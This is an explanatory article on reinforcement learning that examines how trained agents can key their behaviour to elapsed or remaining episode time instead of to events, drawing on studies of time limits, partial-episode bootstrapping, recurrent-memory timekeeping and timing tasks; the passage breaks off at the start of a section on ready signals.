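# Elapsed time and episode length as hidden causes of behavior that looks triggered by events

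## What is the difference between reacting to an event and reacting to the time?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act in an environment many times and rewarding good results. When a trained agent changes its behavior just after an event, such as a light turning green, it may be reacting to the event or to the time. If the light turned green at the same moment in every training run, the agent may have learned to act at that moment and ignore the light, and we couldn't tell which from its ordinary behavior.

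Suppose that every training run lasts 100 steps. An alarm sounds at step 50, and the agent leaves the room at step 52. At least three rules fit this record equally well:

- leave two steps after the alarm (the alarm policy);
- leave at step 52 (the step-count policy);
- leave when 48 steps remain (the countdown policy).

The alarm policy is event-triggered, meaning that the alarm causes the change in behavior no matter when it sounds. The step-count and countdown policies are clock-triggered, since elapsed or remaining time causes the change whether or not the alarm has sounded.

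### The basic terms

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In the general setup described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent keeps an internal state, and the policy turns that state into an action. The environment then sends back an observation, such as a camera image or a sound level, which the agent uses to update its state. One round of this exchange is a timestep, and a complete run of rounds is an episode.

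*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three examples of how an episode can end: somebody wins a game, a robot falls over, or a drone mission uses up its fixed simulation time. The drone mission has a time limit, a step T at which the environment cuts off the episode if nothing has ended it earlier. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a software library of training environments, distinguishes limits that are part of the task from limits that a designer imposes for convenience. According to the page, if the limit is part of the task, the agent's observation must include some representation of the remaining time.

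Partial observability means that the agent observes only part of its situation. Murphy gives the example of a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action. When two situations that call for different actions look identical to the agent, this is called state aliasing. The usual remedy is memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) defines a memory function as one that condenses past observations and actions into a memory state, which the agent can use to choose actions. In the two common forms Murphy describes, the agent either keeps its last few observations (frame stacking) or uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past from one step to the next.

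An agent's memory limits which of the three policies it could be following. If the alarm lasts a single step, the room is as silent at step 52 as it was at step 30, so an agent with no memory cannot follow the alarm policy. An agent that keeps its last four observations can, because the alarm is still among them. But it cannot count to 52 unless something in view shows the time, such as a timer on the wall. A recurrent agent might follow the alarm or count the steps, and it needs no timer to count. The agent in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) kept producing an interval it had learned even when the researchers showed it blank or unchanging video.

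### Why reward and recordings cannot separate the policies

Murphy writes the probability of an episode as a product of factors. For an agent with memory the product takes this form, where hₜ stands for everything the agent has observed and done up to step t, and aₜ for its action:

P(episode) = P(start) × the product, over all steps, of π(aₜ | hₜ) × P(what the environment does next)

A policy π affects the probability of an episode only through the probabilities it gives to actions after histories that arise. In the alarm example, every training history has the alarm at step 50 and the limit at step 100, and the three policies choose the same action after each of these histories. They therefore generate the same episodes with the same probabilities, and since expected reward is an average over episodes, they earn the same expected reward. A recording of normal behavior is a sample from those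 episodes, so even ten thousand more hours of recordings would not help distinguish the policies.

Exploration, in which the agent tries other actions during training, may not separate the effect of the event from that of the time, but it does help with a closely related problem. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studies policy confounding, in which an agent's own routine creates misleading correlations. In one example, an agent that can see both its location and the current timestep crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding penalty cells. Once it has settled on one route from one starting cell, the timestep alone determines where it is, so the best policy can use the timestep and ignore location. This works until something pushes the agent off its route.

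Suau and colleagues tested the general effect in small mazes, where agents had learned to use their location instead of a signal they should have remembered. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's own episodes, got worse at handling unfamiliar routes as they came to favor one route. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored older episodes, kept performing well as long as the store was large. In one maze, replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline.

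These remedies work because the agent's own actions produce the coincidence, so different actions remove it. The alarm schedule is a harder case because the alarm sounds at step 50 whatever the agent does. Exploration can't produce an episode that reaches step 52 without an alarm, so only the environment's designer can create one.

The three policies earn equal reward but are not necessarily equally likely to emerge, because the learning method will tend toward whichever cue is easier to pick up. A loud alarm may well be easier than a count of 52 steps, but a visible timer is also a very easy cue. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) examined agents trained on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with reward for moving forward through the level. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent highlighted the scoreboard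 and timer in the corner of the screen. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the reward at which they normally stopped training. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average score on 11 unseen levels from 1052 to 1141 for one network design and from 1130 to 1250 for another. The scoreboard shows more than the time, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the clock, but it does show that an agent can reach a high training score using an indicator that merely advances along with the game.

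Watching an agent play is a poor way to find out whether it is reacting to events or to the time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) set up a case where they knew in advance what the agents could rely on. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the screen of three Atari games, encoding the move an expert agent would make. Control agents received random values in those pixels, so they had to use the game itself. All the agents reached or exceeded human baseline scores, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

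They also showed 31 students clips of one agent of each kind playing *Breakout*, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks. 48% thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy, while 36% chose the control agent, and 68% thought the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball. After seeing maps of what influenced each agent, 68% correctly named the hint pixels. The ball was a reasonable guess because the agent's moves in the clips fitted the ball's path, just as the departure always follows the alarm in the alarm example.

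The same paper describes an unplanned case involving an agent trained on *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. It looked to the researchers as though the agent lured its opponent to one side and then aimed at the other. The influence maps showed that, while setting up the shot, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, and not even to the ball. Because the ball and opponent moved in a fully predictable way, a precise series of actions was enough to set up the shot. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to that opponent.

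### Three clocks

Any of three quantities could determine when the agent leaves. Elapsed time, t, is the number of steps since the episode began. Remaining time is T − t, where T is the episode length. Time since the event is t − τ, where τ is the step at which the event occurs.

With T = 100 and τ = 50 throughout training, remaining time is 100 − t and time since the alarm is t − 50, so an agent that knows elapsed time, remaining time or time since the alarm can work out the other two. Changing the schedule changes these relationships, so agents that rely on different measures of time can depart at different steps, as shown below. The countdown column assumes an agent that can see how many steps remain.

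| Alarm (τ) | Limit (T) | Alarm policy | Step-count policy | Countdown policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 20 | 100 | 22 | 52 | 52 |
| 80 | 100 | 82 | 52 | 52 |
| none | 100 | never | 52 | 52 |
| 50 | 140 | 52 | 52 | 92 |
| 80 | 140 | 82 | 52 | 92 |

Moving the alarm while the limit stays at 100 distinguishes the alarm policy from the other two, but the step-count and countdown policies still leave at the same step in every row. Moving only the limit distinguishes the countdown policy, but not the alarm policy from the step-count policy. So the alarm and the limit both have to vary, independently of each other. If a designer used many limits but always placed the alarm 50 steps before the end, the alarm and countdown policies would both leave at step T − 48 in every episode.

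The assumption about the countdown column matters because an agent trained only on 100-step episodes, with no countdown on display, would have no reason to distinguish elapsed time from time remaining. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that if the time limit never varies, elapsed time gives an agent all the information it needs about the end, and the agent can measure elapsed time for itself. For such an agent, "leave at step 52" and "leave when 48 steps remain" would be the same computation. If someone lengthens the episode without telling the agent, it will still leave at step 52.

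Other policies are possible besides these three. An agent that leaves as soon as the alarm has sounded and at least 52 steps have passed would fit the training record perfectly. It stays in the room if there is no alarm and leaves at step 80 if the alarm sounds then, so it seems to respond to the alarm. Only an early alarm shows that its behavior also depends on elapsed time. If the alarm sounds at step 20, the agent stays until step 52.

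### Why the difference matters

The claim that an agent "responds to the alarm" implies that moving or removing the alarm would change when the agent leaves. For a clock-triggered agent, that prediction is wrong. If the alarm sounds at step 20, an agent with the step-count policy stays in the room for 32 more steps. If it sounds at step 80, the agent has already left 28 steps earlier for no visible reason, and if it never sounds, the agent leaves anyway. A perfect score on the training schedule does not reveal any of this. Going by the clock is sometimes correct, for example when a risk is worth taking only at the very end of an episode, so the problem is mistaking one kind of policy for the other.

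Robots make the same mistake when they are supposed to count events. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied a policy that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images, a written instruction and a memory of the episode so far. The robot had to pick up a cube and put it on a target a set number of times, then press a button. Finishing the last repetition should trigger the press. The robot succeeded in 47 of 50 episodes, which looks like good evidence that it counts.

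Zhang and An then made the robot hold still twice per episode, for five seconds each time. They call each pause a null event because it takes time but changes nothing the task depends on. Success fell to 16 of 50, and nearly all the failures were early presses. In one episode that called for three repetitions, the robot pressed the button after two, at almost the same step as when it had run without pauses. When the researchers kept images of the pauses out of the robot's memory and stopped its time stamps from advancing, success returned to about its earlier level, although the arm still paused for just as long. The robot had learned from demonstrations that ran at a steady pace with almost no idle stretches, so nothing in training had penalized it for using time to judge its progress.

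## When should an agent's behavior depend on the time left?

Zhang and An's robot should not have relied on elapsed time, because its task was to count repetitions. Other tasks end at a fixed time, and in those the best action can change as the end approaches, even if nothing else has changed. A football team that is one goal down may send its goalkeeper forward in the last minute, though it would be foolish to do so in the first minute.

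Pardo and colleagues set out this question for deep reinforcement learning in 2018. Researchers in dynamic programming and optimal control already knew that a plan with a deadline must account for the time left, but this had been largely overlooked in reinforcement learning and its popular benchmarks. Like Gymnasium's documentation, their paper distinguishes limits that belong to the task from limits that a designer imposes for convenience, in this case to give the agent more varied experience. The agent needs to know how much time is left if the limit belongs to the task, but should otherwise behave as though there were no limit.

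### Why remaining time is part of the state

The agent's aim is to maximize its return, the total of the rewards still to come. For a task that ends at step T, the return from step t is

G(t, T) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1) R(T)

Here R(k) is the reward at step k, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the sum stops at T, γ can equal 1, so that every reward counts in full. Without a time limit, the sum has infinitely many terms, and γ has to be below 1 to keep it finite.

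The value function is the return that the agent can expect from a given situation under its policy π:

v(s, T − t) = the expected value of G(t, T), given state s at step t

To predict its future reward in a task with a time limit, an agent needs to know how much time is left. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright. With 100 steps left it can expect up to 100 more points, and with one step left it can expect at most one, even if its posture is identical. A state is supposed to contain all the present information that helps predict what comes next (the Markov property), so in a task that ends after T steps, the state should include the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues describe such a task as a stack of T copies of the environment, one for each timestep. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, until an action in the last copy ends the episode.

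The best policy therefore usually changes with time. According to *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021), an optimal policy can always ignore time when the horizon is infinite, but rarely when it is finite.

Pardo and colleagues credit Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997) with first showing the importance of time in reinforcement learning. Harada noted that one can handle a deadline by adding time to the state and running an ordinary infinite-horizon algorithm, but argued that this is inefficient because it ignores what is known about the environment. If the rewards and physics are the same at every step, a move tried with 40 steps left would have had the same result with 12 left, so the agent can learn about both situations from one attempt. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that does this by keeping a separate value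 estimate for each number of steps ahead and updating all of them after a single move. Pardo and colleagues gave up this efficiency for a more general formulation that allows the rewards and physics to change with time, in which case the agent may learn little from a move at one step about the same move at another.

### What goes wrong when the agent cannot see the time

If an agent's observation omits the remaining time, moments that differ only in the time left look the same to the agent, a problem called state aliasing. This can prevent the agent from reaching the best policy and can corrupt what it learns during training.

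The Last Moment problem shows the first kind of harm. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it loses a point at every further step there. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, which earns 1 point. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this plan. An agent with neither a timer nor a memory can't tell one step in A from another, so it has to jump with the same probability at each one.

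With T = 2, a jump on the first step gains 1 and then loses 1, so only a jump on the second step ends with a positive score. The expected score is p(1 − p), which peaks at only 0.25, when p = ½. With T = 3, a jump on the first step ends at −1, and the expected score is −p + p(1 − p)². This is never above zero, so the agent does best by never jumping. In a revised version of the paper, Pardo and colleagues give the same answer for every T above 2.

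The second kind of harm comes from the way many agents learn values. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent adjusts its estimate of the old state's value toward a target. For an agent that sees the time, the target is:

- r, if the episode has ended;
- r + γ v̂(s′, T − t − 1), if it has not.

The symbol v̂ stands for the agent's current estimate of a value, and using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. An agent that cannot see the time receives both kinds of target for the same observation, depending on whether the limit fell at that step, and it learns an average of the two. Timeouts then look to it like random danger. Pardo and colleagues point out that this apparent danger depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent stays in its starting place for the whole episode, that place seems to end the episode with probability 1/T per step, but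 if the agent always leaves at once, the place seems completely safe.

The Two-Goal Gridworld is a numerical example of this. The agent starts each episode in a random cell of a grid, with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. It loses 1 point for each move and none for staying put, and the episode ends after three steps or when it reaches a goal. The researchers used tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each cell, with random actions during training and a discount factor of 0.99.

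In the cells next to the goals, the values converge to 49 and 19. These values are correct, because a single move reaches the goal however much time is left. Farther away, the agent that cannot see the time learns

v(s) = ⅔ × (−1 + 0.99 × the best neighboring value) + ⅓ × (−1)

The fractions arise because the agent might have one, two or three steps left. In two of these three cases, the episode continues after the move, so the target includes the value of the next cell. When only one step is left, the episode ends and the target is just the penalty for the move. The table shows the results for cells at different distances from the 50-point goal, ignoring the other goal.

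| Moves to the goal | True value, 3 steps left | True value, 2 steps left | True value, 1 step left | Value learned without the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |

The true value is 0 where the goal is too far away, because the best choice there is to stay put. The error is clearest in the last row, where the learned value is 12 even though no agent can make four moves in three steps. Value has spread outward from cell to cell, so the agent that cannot see the time always sets off for the nearest goal, even when it cannot arrive before the episode ends. The agent that sees the time has a separate table for each step, and it learns to stay put when the goal is out of reach.

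An agent in this gridworld can follow the best policy without a clock, using only its position. It goes to a goal if it starts within three moves of one and otherwise stays where it is. Leaving out the time harms only the learning. Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the complete return of each episode, avoid the leak because they never use the estimated value of the next cell. They still can't solve the Last Moment problem, where the best policy itself depends on the time.

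### Changes of behavior that the countdown causes

In Queue of Cars, the agent drives behind a slow line of traffic and must reach an exit nine slots ahead. Staying in the queue is safe and has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent that saw the remaining time learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Agents that did not see it could only learn a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each slot, and they learned different poor mixes depending on the random seed.

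The best action can change abruptly as time runs out. An agent one slot from the exit should wait with two steps left but overtake with one, assuming that an attempt to overtake that neither succeeds nor ends in a crash leaves it where it was. With one step left, overtaking gives it an 80% chance of getting out, against 50% for waiting. With two steps left, it can wait first and overtake only if the queue doesn't move, which gives it a 90% chance (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), against 88% for overtaking at once (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8). By the same arithmetic, an agent two slots away should start overtaking with three steps left.

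An agent that overtakes because time is running out can look as if it is reacting to being held up. Suppose it is one slot from the exit with three steps left. It waits twice, the queue doesn't move either time, and it pulls out. Someone watching would probably think the two stalls triggered the overtaking. But the stalls matter only because they use up time. If the agent had reached the same slot with ten steps left, two stalls would not have made it overtake.

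The other example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that saw the remaining time learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot gains some extra distance and loses no reward by falling, because the episode is over. The agent that did not see the time never learned to dive. With a discount factor of 1, it learned to stay in place and collect the reward for remaining upright.

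No event triggers the robot's dive, but an observer could easily mistake something for a trigger. A robot that hops at a steady speed will be near the same spot at step 290 of every episode, so if the floor had a line there, the line would seem to trigger the dive. An observer who saw only the last second of the recording might think the robot had tripped. Similarly, in the Last Moment problem, a lamp that came on one step before the end of every episode would appear to make the agent jump.

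The agent is right to use the countdown in all three tasks. To distinguish legitimate from accidental dependence on time, we can ask whether the best action would still depend on the time if the agent knew everything else about its situation. For the Hopper dive it would, because the same dive would be disastrous at step 100. In the alarm example, once the agent knows whether the alarm has sounded and how long ago, the step number adds nothing to the decision to leave.

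The answer depends on the task the designer has in mind, which may differ from the training episodes. If a building's alarm really will sound at step 50 every day, an agent may reasonably use that schedule. Its dependence on time is accidental if the alarm sounds at step 50 only because somebody wrote the simulator that way.

### When the limit is only a training convenience

A robot that should walk all day has no use for a photo finish. If its training episodes last 300 steps, the end of an episode says nothing about the task, and the designer wants the agent to value its last position as though the walk were going to continue. Pardo and colleagues' solution is partial-episode bootstrapping, which changes the learning target to:

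- r, if the task itself has ended, for example because the robot fell;
- r + γ v̂(s′) otherwise, including when the time limit cut off the episode.

The value function no longer depends on the remaining time. When an episode times out, the agent uses its own estimate of the rewards it would have received if the episode had continued. The method therefore needs reasonably good estimates, and the researchers recommend starting episodes from varied states so that the agent explores enough to make them.

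In the gridworld, this change alone made the agent head for the 50-point goal from every cell, which is the right policy when time is unlimited. On Hopper, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In the main comparison, training episodes lasted 300 steps and test episodes up to a million, and the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly outperformed the standard one. It also did better at pushing a cube to a series of targets, with training episodes of 50 steps and tests of 1,000.

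Bootstrapping at timeouts also helped agents that learn from stored experience. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different places, so old records of timeouts become misleading. Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier result in which storing more experience badly slowed learning in a gridworld. When they bootstrapped at the timeouts, the amount stored made almost no difference.

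Later studies disagree about how much this matters. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots and found that bootstrapping at timeouts raised total reward by about 10% to 20%. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250,000 agents to compare design choices across five simulated-robot tasks, and saw no apparent effect from handling timeouts properly. They suggest that their limit of 1,000 steps was too long for it to matter. But Rudin and colleagues' episodes lasted up to 20 seconds at 50 decisions per second, which is also 1,000 steps, so length alone cannot explain the disagreement. The results may differ because agents survived to the limit more often in one study than in the other,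 though neither study tested this.

### How software marks a timeout

The correction works only if the learning code receives the reason an episode ended. Older versions of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, returned a single "done" signal for every kind of ending and put the reason in a separate field that many programmers did not know about. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 its developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled the difference between kinds of ending correctly. The foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, replaced "done" with two signals. "Terminated" means that the task itself has ended, and "truncated" means that something outside the task cut the episode off. Gymnasium's current advice is to bootstrap after truncation but not after termination.

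A time limit can count as either termination or truncation. If the limit is part of the task, reaching it is termination. However, Gymnasium's source code shows that TimeLimit, the library's standard tool for imposing a limit, always sends the truncated signal. A designer who uses it for a task that really ends at T, and then follows the advice on bootstrapping, will credit the agent with rewards after T that it can never receive.

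Some robotics libraries make the designer's choice explicit. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.direct_rl_env_cfg* includes a setting for whether the task has a finite horizon. It is off by default, so the agent should bootstrap when time runs out. mjlab, another library for training simulated robots, has the same setting with the same default. If the designer turns it on, the agent receives a signal that the episode truly ended when it reaches the time limit.

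Gymnasium's TimeAwareObservation wrapper, described in *Observation Wrappers*, can also add elapsed time to the agent's observations, as the number of steps taken so far. This is enough to determine the time left if the step limit is fixed, but if the limit varies, the designer has to supply the remaining time separately.

### What correct handling of timeouts leaves unsolved

Partial-episode bootstrapping corrects the learning target at the end of an episode, but it doesn't address an event that always happens at the same time mid-episode. In the alarm example, suppose the 100-step limit is a convenience and the designer bootstraps there correctly. The agent no longer has a reason to prepare for step 100. But the alarm still sounds at step 50 in every episode, so the rule "leave at step 52" still earns the same reward as the rule "leave two steps after the alarm".

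A schedule can easily get into training that handles timeouts well. Rudin and colleagues, for example, pushed their robots every 10 seconds, in episodes of up to 20 seconds, to teach them to keep their balance. If the 10 seconds run from the start of each episode, the first push always comes at the same step, and an agent with a memory could learn to brace for it then. Bootstrapping at the 20-second limit would not discourage this.

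Agents doing tasks with a real deadline should be shown the remaining time, but this can make it easier for them to depend on time accidentally. An agent needs the countdown to choose its final moves well, but can also use it to predict anything else that happens on schedule. Pardo and colleagues note that when the starting state is fixed and nothing is random, an optimal policy can rely on time alone, and that such a policy may be easier to learn than one that responds to observations.

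Removing the timer from an agent's observations does not reliably stop its behavior from depending on the time left. An agent that can count steps needs no timer when the limit never varies, and Pardo and colleagues note that observations may contain other clues to the time, such as how far a robot has traveled. The Farama Foundation describes a time limit as outside the agent's knowledge because the observations do not contain it, and Rudin and colleagues likewise write that a timeout is unpredictable because they withheld the episode time. Both statements hold for an agent that has no memory and sees nothing that changes steadily with time, but not for agents in general.

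Pardo and colleagues prefer to tell the agent explicitly how much time remains, partly because this makes it easier to diagnose what the agent has learned. A researcher can change the time given to the agent, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent acts differently. If the agent keeps its own count, the researcher first has to find out where and how it does so.

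## How can an agent keep time without being given a clock?

An agent can tell the time without a timer if something available to it changes predictably from one step to the next. The agent in the alarm example could count steps in its memory, walk along a wall at a steady speed so that its position shows how long it has been walking, or watch a candle burn down.

### Counting in memory

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, tested whether agents could measure a length of time and then reproduce it. They adapted a task from experiments on people and monkeys, in which the agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by shifting its gaze in small steps. Each trial has four stages:

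1. The agent looks at a cross in the center of the screen, and a "Go" target appears.
2. After a short delay, a red "Ready" cue flashes.
3. After an interval of 10 to 100 frames, a yellow "Set" cue flashes.
4. The agent has to wait for the same length of time again and then look at the target.

On each trial, the interval was a random multiple of 10 frames, between about 0.17 and 1.67 seconds. The agent earned a reward if its wait matched the interval within a tolerance, which tightened as the agent succeeded. Because the interval varied, the agent could not succeed by acting at a fixed step of the episode and had to measure the time between two events.

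One version of the agent had an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network designed to hold information over many steps. This agent reproduced all ten intervals almost perfectly. It also reproduced intervals absent from its training, including some outside the trained range, so it had learned a general rule and not just ten separate durations.

Deverett and colleagues then summarized the activity of the LSTM's 128 units as a single number by taking their main pattern of variation. The agent had learned to use this number as a counter, which rose steadily after the Ready cue, started to fall at the Set cue, and returned to its starting level once the same interval had passed again. With a 60-frame interval, for example, it would rise for 60 frames and fall for 60.

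The agent did just as well when the researchers fixed the LSTM's weights at their random starting values and let only the rest of the network learn. This is probably because a recurrent network's state always depends on its previous state. Even with random weights, its activity keeps changing after a flash, and the layers that read it can learn which pattern goes with which delay. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found that almost all the units in their untrained recurrent networks carried information about elapsed time. A designer who adds recurrent memory to help an agent remember events therefore also gives it a signal it can learn to use for timing.

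### Keeping time by moving

Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent with no memory, whose actions depended only on the current image. It still learned the task, although more slowly and less accurately. Its waits were more variable, it tended to overshoot the shortest intervals and undershoot the longest, and it did worse on intervals it had not been trained on.

The researchers worked out how by recording where the agent looked. The agent with an LSTM kept its gaze near the central cross until the Set cue. The memoryless agent kept moving:

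1. When the Ready cue flashes, its gaze sets off along a path that is much the same in every trial.
2. At each frame, the image depends on where the agent is looking, and the agent uses it to choose the next small movement. Its progress along the path therefore reflects the time since the Ready cue.
3. When the Set cue flashes, the gaze leaves the path at whatever point it has reached and starts along another regular path.
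4. The agent follows this second path to the target. The longer the interval was, the farther the whole route extends, so the gaze arrives later.

Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, in which some animals coordinate by changing their surroundings. Here the agent leaves information for itself. They compare it to the behavior of rats that learned to time an interval by developing a fixed routine of movements that lasted about that long.

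So ruling out memory doesn't rule out timekeeping. Suppose the agent in the alarm example has no memory but can see where it is in the room. It could follow the step-count policy by walking a fixed route from the start of every episode and reaching the exit at step 52, whether or not the alarm had sounded. It could also follow the alarm policy by waiting in one spot and starting to walk to the exit when the alarm sounded. Its position would then show that the alarm had gone off, even after the room was silent again.

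This kind of clock has a limited range. If nothing in view changes except the agent's position, and the agent always makes the same move from the same place, then once it returns to a place it has to repeat what it did before. With 12 distinguishable positions, it can count at most about 12 steps before it repeats itself. If its moves are partly random, it can wait longer, but not for a precise number of steps.

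*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically how an agent's surroundings can serve as memory. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different observation came earlier. If a reader folds down the corner of a page to mark her place, for example, the fold guarantees that she saw the page unfolded before. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, at least one earlier observation can be left out without losing any information about what comes next.

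They also trained agents to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. A simple agent with 16 learned weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights that could not. The path also shows the way to the goal, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of remembering. But the researchers report that a trail the agent leaves as it moves can also reduce the memory it needs, although nobody designed the agent to use one. They did not test timing, but a trail that grows at every step would be a clock as well as a record of where the agent had been.

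Movement can also make it hard to tell what an agent is tracking. Lin and colleagues trained agents to remember through a delay which of two stimuli they had seen. When the agents had to stay in place, their recurrent units carried information about elapsed time. When the agents could walk around, the units still seemed tuned to particular moments, but statistical tests found significant information only about location.

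### Rhythms and changing scenes

A recurrent network can also keep time with a rhythm. In the main experiment of *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, an agent watched a video one frame at a time and had to mark every fourth frame. It gained a point for each correct mark and lost one for each mistimed or missing mark. The activity of its LSTM units rose and fell every four frames, and the units that most influenced the marking action oscillated most strongly.

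This agent may have developed a rhythm instead of a counter because it had to repeat one fixed interval, whereas Deverett and colleagues' agent had to measure a new one in each trial. The design of the networks may also have mattered. Deverett and colleagues used one LSTM both to choose actions and to estimate value. The video agent had a separate network for each job, and the researchers examined only the one that chose actions. When Lin and colleagues separated the two jobs, the units that chose actions oscillated, while many of those that estimated value rose or fell steadily. Discounted future reward depends on how far away the reward is, so learning to estimate it can lead a network to track time even if choosing actions does not require it.

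In another version of the video task, the agent had to wait for a red frame, which appeared at a random point, before marking intervals. Strong oscillations at about the right frequency began only after that frame. The agent's timing therefore started from the event, so an agent that keeps time is not necessarily clock-triggered. Even the alarm policy involves a short count, since the agent leaves two steps after the alarm.

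The changing scene seems to have helped the video agent learn to keep time. Once trained, the agent could keep time on blank video, and it still scored 4.35 out of 5 on random frames. But none of the new agents trained from the start on blank, unchanging or random frames learned the task in the same amount of training. The researchers conclude that the original agent used coherent changes in the video to develop its sense of time and then no longer needed them. Removing a changing feature after training may therefore not remove the clock it helped to create. Agents do not always need a moving picture to learn timing, since Deverett and colleagues' agents learned from a few simple cues on a screen.

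Agents can also pick up a rhythm from regular changes in their surroundings. In *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Labash, Stelzer and colleagues trained agents to forage in an environment with a reliable cycle, similar to day and night. The agents developed a rhythm that was endogenous (generated internally) and entrainable (able to shift to match an outside cycle).

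### Waiting for the right time or checking constantly

An agent that acts at the right moment may have been trying the action all along rather than keeping time. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a set of timing tasks based on a cooking game. The agent moves around a small grid, puts an onion in an oven, waits for the soup to cook, and takes it to a delivery counter. In the fixed-interval task, cooking takes a set number of steps, from 4 to 24 depending on the experiment. The agent can see that the oven is on, but not how long it has been on or when the soup is done.

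The agent receives 1 point for delivering the soup. Trying to take the soup out too early has no effect and no penalty, so the agent can do well by trying the oven at every step, which requires no sense of time. To identify agents that wait, Pednekar and colleagues measure the "first oven check", the time on the oven's hidden timer when the agent begins the unbroken run of attempts that ends with it taking the soup. A value of zero means the agent tried constantly from the moment the oven came on. A value near the cooking time suggests it waited until the soup was about to be ready.

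They compared three kinds of network:

- a CNN (convolutional neural network), which has no memory here;
- an LSTM;
- a CTRNN (continuous-time recurrent neural network), a recurrent network modeled more closely on biological neurons.

The table gives the average time of the first oven check for the CNN and for the largest version of each recurrent network, which had 256 memory units.

| Cooking time (steps) | CNN | LSTM | CTRNN |
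|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 3.96 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 5.90 | 4.56 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 8.67 | 6.78 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 11.96 | 8.83 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 17.12 | 12.53 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 23.73 | 16.92 |

The CNN agent tried the oven almost constantly, whatever the cooking time. The LSTM agent began its final run of attempts close to the right moment. The CTRNN agent began its final run earlier than the LSTM agent did, but the start still shifted later as the cooking time increased. Recurrent agents with only 8 memory units were less consistent, and some never learned to deliver the soup.

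Pednekar and colleagues also counted the different action sequences each agent used while it waited. An agent that always makes the same movements may be using them as its clock, as the memoryless agent did with its gaze path. The larger recurrent agents used many different sequences, which suggests that they kept time internally.

But the first oven check ignores early attempts that the agent breaks off. An agent that tried the oven at every second step would score 12 for a 12-step cooking time without any sense of time. One that tried at irregular moments could also score close to the cooking time, and it would produce many different sequences of actions. A record of every attempt would show whether the LSTM agents waited.

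Better evidence comes from tasks in which the agent cannot succeed just by trying repeatedly. In one, the agent can take the soup out at any time but earns the full reward only for doing so at exactly the right step. LSTM agents of every size learned at least one duration, though the first was only 2 or 3 steps long. All the CTRNN agents failed. Two runs of an LSTM with just 8 units learned four durations, more than the larger LSTMs did. The 8-unit LSTM also used fewer sequences of actions, so Pednekar and colleagues suggest that a fixed routine of movements may be better for exact timing, although they consider two runs only preliminary evidence.

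### When a ready signal and elapsed time are both available

In another Chronocooked task, a visible signal shows when the soup is ready. The oven runs for either a short or a long time, such as 4 or 12 steps, with equal probability. The agent must then collect the soup and take it to one counter if the cooking time was short and to another if it was long.

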